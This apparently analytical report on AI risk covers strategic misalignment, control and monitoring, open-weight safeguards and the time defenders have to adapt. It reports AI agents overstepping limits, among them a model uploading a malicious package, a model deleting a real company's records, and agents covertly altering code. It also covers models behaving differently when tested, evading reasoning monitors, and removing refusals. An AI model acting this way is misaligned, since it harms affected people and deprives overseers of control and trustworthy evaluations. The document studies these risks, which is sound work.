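A strategic system takes account of the people who might stop it. It might behave well while they are watching and pursue some other goal when they aren't, or it might hide what it has done. It can do this without being conscious or malicious, as long as it can work out when scrutiny is likely and act differently as a result.

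Harm alone is not enough to tell whether a system is misaligned. Großmann points out that a well-aligned system can do damage by accident, while a misaligned one may do none. If people decide only afterwards what they had intended, they can call almost any failure misalignment.

One of the break-ins described in the last section shows how much work it takes to tell whether a system pursued a goal its users did not choose. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first treated the episode as closer to an operational failure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company also told Congress that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim.

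Anthropic's researchers then restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that the company should not have relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. But the model stuck to its exercise and hid nothing, so the incident was mostly the result of a badly specified goal, with some self-serving reasoning.

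### Why tools are a poor guide to strategic behaviour

Crash tests, safety inspections and product recalls all depend on defects staying the same when people examine them. A worn brake pad, for example, is equally worn whether or not a mechanic is looking at it. A badly specified goal is harder to notice, but it also stays the same while people investigate.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are probably the closest an ordinary tool has come to strategic behaviour. Their software detected official emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring exhaust during real journeys. Engineers had written the software to do this, so there were people to prosecute and code to remove. If an AI system learned during training to behave differently when tested, there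 might be no engineer who knew about it and no line of code for an inspector to find.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, draws the same boundary even though she generally favours adaptation. She wants governments to prepare for AI misuse instead of trying to keep capable models out of most hands indefinitely, and she sees this as a variation on how societies have usually handled dangerous tools. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explicitly leaves out the risk of losing control of AI itself. People have long experience of bad actors with stronger tools, she writes, but none of machines "smarter and more capable than us", and she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work there.

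### Employees, toads and bacteria

Disloyal employees are a better comparison for these systems than tools are, because they have goals of their own and hide them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, passed two lie-detector tests before his arrest in 1994. Organisations have always had to deal with disloyalty, and they respond by extending trust slowly, splitting sensitive jobs between several people and auditing the results.

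In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, conduct that would get an employee dismissed. The researchers invented these high-stakes scenarios, so the results don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work.

Employers' controls carry over to AI fairly well, apart from the threat of prison. Unlike employers, developers can also put a model back into the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail and examine the activity inside it. But an audit works best when the auditor understands the work about as well as the person doing it, and Toner doubts that people auditing AI will continue to understand its work that well.

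Invasive species pursue goals that nobody gave them, but they do so without a plan. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, spread across the north of the country and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. This is a useful warning about releasing something that reproduces, but toads don't study the people trapping them, as an advanced AI system might study the people trying to control it.

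Bacteria get around countermeasures without planning to. An antibiotic kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if developers penalise every deception they catch during AI training, they may end up favouring deception they can't catch. Großmann reports that training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can encourage the model to hide what it is doing.

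Doctors deal with resistance in tuberculosis by giving several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in a hundred million resists the second, only about one in a hundred trillion resists both, and no patient carries that many. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of resistance arise independently. The failure probabilities of layered AI safeguards can be multiplied in the same way only if the safeguards fail independently.

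### Copies that fail together

A company might check an agent's work with three reviewers that each miss 1 harmful act in 10. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 harmful act in 1,000 will get past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, 1 in 10 will still get past them, however many the company adds.

Shared flaws can also make failures happen at the same time. If 1,000 organisations each ran an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day, independent failures would affect about one organisation a day. If the failures all had a single cause, all 1,000 organisations would be affected at once, about every three years on average. Ordinary software can fail this way too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians could repair them one by one because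 none of the computers was working against the repair.

Evidence is mixed on how similarly copies of a model behave. In another of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target of an exercise, and all four attacked it. But Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 overstepped in only a minority of its runs in the AI Security Institute's tests. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs seen by the copy that uploaded the malicious package, but without the preceding work, the fresh copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A fresh copy may therefore be a useful check on one deep in a task, although both will have any flaw that came from their training.

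### Defenders that rely on the same systems

In 1987 the FBI asked Robert Hanssen to help find a Soviet spy in its ranks, unaware that he was the spy. AI developers take a similar risk when they use their models to watch their models, but they have little choice, because no human staff could read hundreds of millions of transcripts. Claude reviewed the millions of transcripts that Anthropic's automated search had flagged, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's own assessment of the risk.

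Anthropic also checked whether its newer defences would have caught the break-ins. Live monitors that can block an action reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. One AI system's mistaken reasoning can therefore mislead another even if the first isn't plotting. Anthropic says it is making this monitor harder to mislead. Combining different kinds of monitors would also help, as combining drugs does in medicine, because one may catch what another misses.

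### When a model recognises a test

Testing a model before release is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way afterwards. That is now hard to assume, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model showed awareness of being tested and reasoned about being graded at significant rates, as Claude Opus 4.8 had.

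Mythos 5 otherwise did well in Anthropic's tests of its behaviour, performing about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that it was overstepping. A model that can tell when it is overstepping and when it is being tested has two of the abilities it would need to misbehave selectively.

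If a model suspected a test in 90 per cent of scenarios and never overstepped in those, an overall overstepping rate of 3 per cent would mean that it overstepped in 30 per cent of the rest. A model that overstepped 3 per cent of the time whether or not it suspected a test would get the same score. Testers could compare the scenarios in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

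Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic built a simulated version of the software-library incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. If they would have held back in a real environment, the test overstated the danger.

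nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, raised the underlying problem about the safety report for Claude Opus 4, asking whether a deceptive model would have led to the same observations. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was dangerous, but noted that very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the report.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's risk report tries to answer the objection that models could hide their misalignment. Much of its argument depends on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. If models can't hide serious misalignment, then finding none is good evidence that there is none.

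The strength of that evidence depends on how good the checks are. If someone initially puts the chance that a model is strategically misaligned at 5 per cent, a clean result from checks that catch 80 per cent of such models lowers it to about 1 per cent. A clean result from checks that catch only 10 per cent lowers it to about 4.5 per cent. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may be better at covert behaviour, and more aware of tests, than it believes.

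As of July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the low rating as their best guess, but attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

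METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. It cited the model's limitations, which are a temporary protection because developers are working hard to remove them.

### The case that control is ordinary engineering

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They expect better AI to improve both deception and its detection. Defenders can also look inside an AI system, which they can't do with a human spy, and many of the defences are outside the model.

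The incidents so far give them a good deal of support. The models in Anthropic's four break-ins had no safeguards against hacking, and the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Biased reasoning has generally become rarer in newer models, and Anthropic has some evidence that extra alignment training is the cause. Engineers have long fixed faults in the same way, by making a change and measuring whether the fault becomes rarer.

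These failures are better described as correctable than as minor, since in one run a model deleted a real company's records. Even so, Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added tests for these particular behaviours afterwards. Engineers have often learned from failures in this way, but this only works when the failures are visible and people survive them.

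The AI Futures Project disputes that control can be enough without alignment, but its deeper disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about how AI will develop. It expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years of its 2025 forecast, leading to systems that would make today's judgements about AI's limits irrelevant. Both sides can therefore accept everything known about today's models and still disagree about whether control will last.

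### Evidence that would separate the two views

If controlling models is an ordinary engineering problem, failure rates should fall as models improve, even in situations developers never trained for. Models should instead behave increasingly differently when they think nobody is checking if strategic behaviour is emerging. Anthropic's finding on biased reasoning favours the engineering view because it came from an evaluation the company had kept out of training. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 showed awareness of being tested, which fits the second view but would also appear if models were simply good at noticing things.

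Records of real use are probably the best place to check whether a model behaves differently outside tests, since it has less reason to suspect a test there. Researchers can also test their oversight by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether anyone notices. Anthropic has done this and found the misbehaviour easy to spot, but says it became less sure what that result shows after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Misbehaviour trained in on purpose may also be cruder than the kind that arises by accident.

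Outsiders need access to do any of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation of the four break-ins that will last at least eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff can share confidential information. Another clean test result would change little, but one well-documented case in which a model, in ordinary use, pursued the same unintended goal across unrelated jobs and hid the evidence would be very hard to describe as a minor fault.

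## Copies that cannot be recalled

If a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers, it can retrain the model or switch it off. It can't do either to a copy on someone else's computer. Few earlier technologies were this hard to withdraw, because most wear out, run out or depend on something a supplier can withhold.

### What happens to a technology after it spreads

| Technology | What happens to the existing stock | How an authority or maker can reduce the danger |
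|---|---|---|
| Explosives | People use them up, and old stock deteriorates | Restrict new sales |
| Cars | They wear out within a couple of decades | Recall them or refuse to register them |
| Firearms | They last for decades but need ammunition | Buy them back or restrict ammunition |
| Nuclear reactors | They stop without fresh fuel every year or two | Withhold the fuel |
| Malicious software | Copies last indefinitely | Repair the flaws it exploits |
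| Model weights | Copies last indefinitely | Restrict the chips that run them, or strengthen whatever they could be used to attack |

Firearms are the physical technology most similar to model weights. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns. The buyback worked because each gun handed in left one fewer in circulation, whereas a person who hands in a copy of a file may have kept another.

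Copying a model also takes very little time or equipment. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection and would fit on a portable hard drive.

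### The export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, governments had the best methods largely to themselves, and American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home but needed a licence to export it. Software companies that wanted foreign customers usually sold them a weaker product. In the mid-1990s, the American version of the Netscape web browser used 128-bit keys and the export version effectively used 40-bit ones. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days by using idle computers to try the possibilities.

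In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave anyone with a home computer encryption that no government was known to be able to break. He had hurried because a Senate bill urged communications companies to make sure that the government could read their customers' messages. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports his lawyer's later statement that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement and never intentionally exported it. Somebody else put the program on the internet and foreigners downloaded it, according to The Ethical Spectacle's *The Zimmerman Case* (1995).

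Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. The Independent reported that the maximum penalty for unlicensed export was 51 months in prison. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, and Zimmermann asked for a licence to export it. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains that American courts were very unlikely to let the government ban the export of a book, but if the book was legal, it was hard to explain why sending the same text electronically was a crime.

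Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. The official in charge told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1996), "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." By then people all over the world had PGP. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program, though no electronic copy had legally left the United States.

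The controls lasted a few more years. The Clinton administration loosened them at the end of 1996, after failing to persuade the public to buy telephones with a chip whose keys the government would hold. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals with stronger products. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls violated the free speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption code. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government let companies export most encryption products after a single review.

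### What the encryption case shows

The episode is very good evidence that a government cannot take back software once it has spread. Convicting Zimmermann would not have deleted a single copy of PGP. The controls did work on companies, which had licences and revenue to lose. For years the controls kept strong encryption out of ordinary products, although anyone determined enough to look for PGP could get it. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old, weak export-strength keys, which software still supported fifteen years after the rules changed.

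Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, count the controls on encryption among the mistakes governments can make out of fear, because encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. They are right about encryption, but the outcome was good because of what PGP does. It protects the people who use it, and although it gives criminals privacy too, it doesn't let them into anyone else's bank account. Strong encryption does harm some people, because ransomware gangs use it to lock files and demand payment. If Zimmermann had written a program that quickly broke other people's encryption, it would have been just as impossible to recall, and its spread would have been a disaster.

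The case therefore supports the claim that open-weight models will stay available whatever governments later decide. It provides very little evidence that this will turn out well, because an AI model can help its user attack as well as defend.

### Why safeguards on open-weight models are weaker

Most safeguards for a model on a company's servers, such as filters and account bans, are outside the weights, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. The copy does include the model's trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) concludes that once a developer releases the weights, its options for monitoring and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently".

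Once one person removes a model's safeguards, they can share the altered model, so nobody else has to repeat the work. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of such models are already available on Hugging Face. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that adapting a model with ordinary, harmless data sometimes makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer can then publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so these admissions come partly from a developer.

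A leading open-weight model may have little protection even before anyone alters it. GLM-5.2, one such model, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

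The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result. It gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But the model never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working software attack step by step with no openly malicious purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested. These findings are compatible with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks also stated no malicious purpose. Testers in both evaluations left the model's own safeguards in place, so the results are closer to the minimum help a criminal could get than to the maximum.

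A refusal isn't always a success, though. Security staff also build working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refuses every such request is useless to them. Models on company servers have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can close those gaps for every user at once.

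### Safeguards that resist removal

Researchers have looked for protections that survive retraining. The best-tested idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program searched the training text for words associated with dangerous biology and either removed each document containing enough of them or passed it to a second program for a closer check. The strictest version removed about 8 per cent of the documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

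Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred rounds.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. Their models were small, with less than a hundredth of GLM-5.2's parameters, and they used a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it, and no combination of defences they tried survived every attack. They also admit that 10,000 rounds isn't very many, because anyone equipped to do a hundred can do many more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good data. The harmless substitute cost its creators more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data would probably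 be harder to assemble.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave, and the effect grew with model size, but retraining the largest models restored the lost performance for about $80. Since many viral sequences are already public, filtering protects such models less than it protects a chatbot whose missing knowledge is hard to collect.

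*DETER* (2026) describes a stronger method, which discourages a model from learning a subject during training. In a test on medical knowledge, undoing this method took about twenty times as much retraining data as undoing filtering alone. That was still only 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports that filtering works better as models grow, but warns that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

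Filtering training data is least promising against hacking. Mythos Preview's skill at hacking came from training in coding and reasoning, and a developer can't leave programming out of a model it sells to programmers. For biology, filtering may still stop someone with little money or expertise. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safe and find that little research on safety tools has been specific to such models.

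### What still limits a downloaded model

Weights can't be used without computers to run them. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, at one byte per parameter, on data-centre chips. At that size the weights need about 753 gigabytes of memory, which means at least six of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few people own six, but renting them would cost $30 an hour at the $5 per chip that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A criminal can afford that for a few days, but the cloud company knows who is paying, so it can refuse a suspicious customer or help the police afterwards.

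Computing power limits the scale of misuse more than whether it happens. Using one agent to attack one company takes a few hours of rented chips, while running thousands of agents at once takes a budget and a supplier. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk from the largest models among well-resourced groups.

The limit also weakens with time. Mathematicians published a practical method of public-key encryption in 1977, but home computers were too slow to use it comfortably until around 1990. AI is moving faster. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer lag the best models by a year or less. Someone who can't run GLM-5.2 today may soon be able to run a smaller model that does the same work.

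A downloaded model may also become obsolete, because defenders with newer models can find and repair the software flaws it is able to find. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that trusted users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became public. An old model becomes less dangerous to a company that installs its updates, but not to a factory that has ignored them for years. In biology, it becomes less dangerous only if suppliers get better at screening orders or medicine improves, because human bodies can't be patched like software. An old model's abilities may also grow after its release, even though its weights stay the same, because people can connect it to better tools.

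### Release, leak and theft

Weights become available in different ways, and each calls for a different precaution. The developer or a government can still delay a deliberate release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would use the time to strengthen its safety controls. After the release, Fasano and colleagues got past those controls in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what CAISI and SaferAI had found in the earlier model.

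A leak happens when someone trusted with the weights passes them on. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. Zimmermann's case was partly a leak too, since he gave PGP to friends and someone else put it online. Restricting weights to trusted people works only if all of them keep the weights private.

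A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so theft may give the technology to one dangerous group without making it available to everyone. A criminal gang, however, might sell or publish what it stole. Developers can reduce theft with better security, but this doesn't stop a competitor from copying a model's behaviour instead of its weights. This is called distillation, and it involves training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to the claim, and Graphistry hasn't proved it.

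### The benefits of openness

The permanence that worries safety researchers is also useful to people who depend on a model. Access to a closed model can disappear. In 2026 US officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos models and later allowed only a limited return, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Once a hospital or small firm has downloaded a model, nobody else can withdraw it or quietly change it.

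Tse and colleagues list many other advantages of open weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and academics can do safety research that requires looking inside a model. Organisations can keep sensitive records on their own computers, work without an internet connection or adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Open weights make it harder for a few companies or countries to control a technology that everyone uses. The AI Security Institute, which stresses the irreversible risk, uses open weights in some of its research.

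Defenders benefit from these models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such tools can stop millions more attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

Permanence can decide whether these benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits but has a 5 per cent chance of enabling $50 billion of harm. If the company keeps the model on its servers and can notice the problem and withdraw it after $2 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million and offering the model is worthwhile. If the company publishes the weights, the expected harm is $2.5 billion, which exceeds the benefits. But if the chance of serious harm is 1 per cent, the expected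 harm from publishing is $500 million, and publishing is worthwhile.

Most open-weight models are much less dangerous than the one in the example, so the benefits of openness probably far outweigh the risks for them. Releasing a model also adds little harm if people can already download a similar one. The first developer to publish the weights of a model with a dangerous new ability is therefore responsible for much more of the risk than those who follow.

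## The time between a warning and a widely available capability

Usually, only a few companies have a dangerous new AI ability for some time before someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. In that period, defenders can see what is coming while most attackers can't yet use it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, and her case against long-term nonproliferation depends on using it well. Past examples of adaptation are encouraging only if the buffer leaves enough time to adapt.

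### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Toner starts from two trends. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. If the price of matching GPT-3 had kept falling tenfold every two years, as it did at first, it would have dropped from $4.6 million in 2020 to about $4,600 in 2026.

Policies can therefore have two kinds of target. A frontier target covers the most capable models of the moment, whatever they can do. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target, and it needs to watch only the few companies that can afford enormous data centres. A fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, and a government would have to watch more people every year. Toner gives the example of export controls on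 chips, which may limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips but are useless for stopping someone from running eight in a basement.

Toner thinks dangerous AI abilities become easier to make over time in a way that nuclear weapons never did. To explain the difference, she imagines that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a small weapon needed and how far it had to be enriched. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks of uranium and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough field, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive every year and would also miss more.

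She suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while, a mild and temporary kind of nonproliferation that she supports. She suspects that many people who argue for nonproliferation want little more than a delay of a year or two. Researchers can start the buffer earlier by forecasting an ability before any model has it. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

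She suggests using the time, for example, to train the staff of power and water companies, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses at once. She offers these as sketches because she isn't an expert in either field.

### How long the buffer lasts

Researchers usually measure the delay between a warning and wide availability by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that performed as well, and counting the time between them.

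The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of AI models in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI has few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

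In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry examined GLM-5.3 using an index of hacking ability. Epoch AI had looked at general ability in May and found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different general index and compared models on particular dates.

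| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
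| Raschka, on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, 29 days later | General | 93 days |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than they are in general, and further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in the simulation because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task going.

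The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It grew between Raschka's two measurements even though Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, hadn't got any worse. If a better open-weight model came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind the frontier on release, the lag would average 109 days. Defenders can use the release-day figure to see how long they had before an ability became public, and the average to see how far behind the frontier an attacker with open weights usually is.

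All of these estimates measure from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true buffer is longer, but the extra time helps defenders only if the company tells them about the private model.

### How fast the frontier moves in the meantime

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed people on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of about 16 minutes.

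In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

These numbers have several limitations. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure how good those models were. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. The 4.7-month estimate comes from only a few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests of general software work imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. These results don't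 show how the models would do against a company that was actively defending itself.

If the length of tasks that frontier models can manage keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 1.8 times in four months and 2.8 times in seven. By the time criminals can download the ability that defenders have been preparing for, the leading companies will have a considerably stronger one, and the time to prepare for that one will already be running out.

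### How long earlier adaptations took

Seat belts and smoking give a sense of how long governments usually take to act on evidence of a danger. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and published a study of 28,000 crashes in 1967 showing how well it worked. Britain made drivers and front-seat passengers wear seat belts in 1983, after several bills had failed in the 1970s. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007.

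These unflattering comparisons are not entirely fair, because much of the delay came from reluctance. The Australian state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970, only three years after Volvo's study. Software companies can move even faster. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default a year after the Blaster worm of August 2003.

Covid-19 is probably the best example of what a determined effort can achieve. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine that December. Those eleven months are still longer than any lag in the table. The vaccine's makers could also build on years of earlier research, and by then the disease had killed more than a million people, which created more urgency than a benchmark score does.

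### Who has to wait for institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow-moving institutions will delay AI's effects. This applies to work but, as they concede in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, not to misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

This concession is damaging because most defenders do have to go through that process. A hospital that wants to replace vulnerable software needs a budget, a supplier, a test on equipment that patients depend on, and staff who know how to use the replacement. The delays that protect its clerks from sudden automation also leave it exposed to attack. Criminals can be slow to change too, since a gang that makes good money from stolen passwords may see little reason to try something new. But attacks can begin as soon as a few gangs adopt a new tool, and the country stays vulnerable until the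 slowest hospitals have caught up.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue from the same facts that if nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by at most a few months, governments should urgently use that time to build resilience. They are open to evaluations before release if these give defenders more time, but they warn that a country relying mainly on restriction would suffer more when someone found a cheaper way to train models. This is close to Toner's position. Since it assumes a delay of only months, their case for adapting to misuse can't rely on the decades they expect AI to take to transform the economy.

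### Project Glasswing

The most ambitious attempt to use a buffer so far is Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Cisco, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Mythos Preview had already found several flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem.

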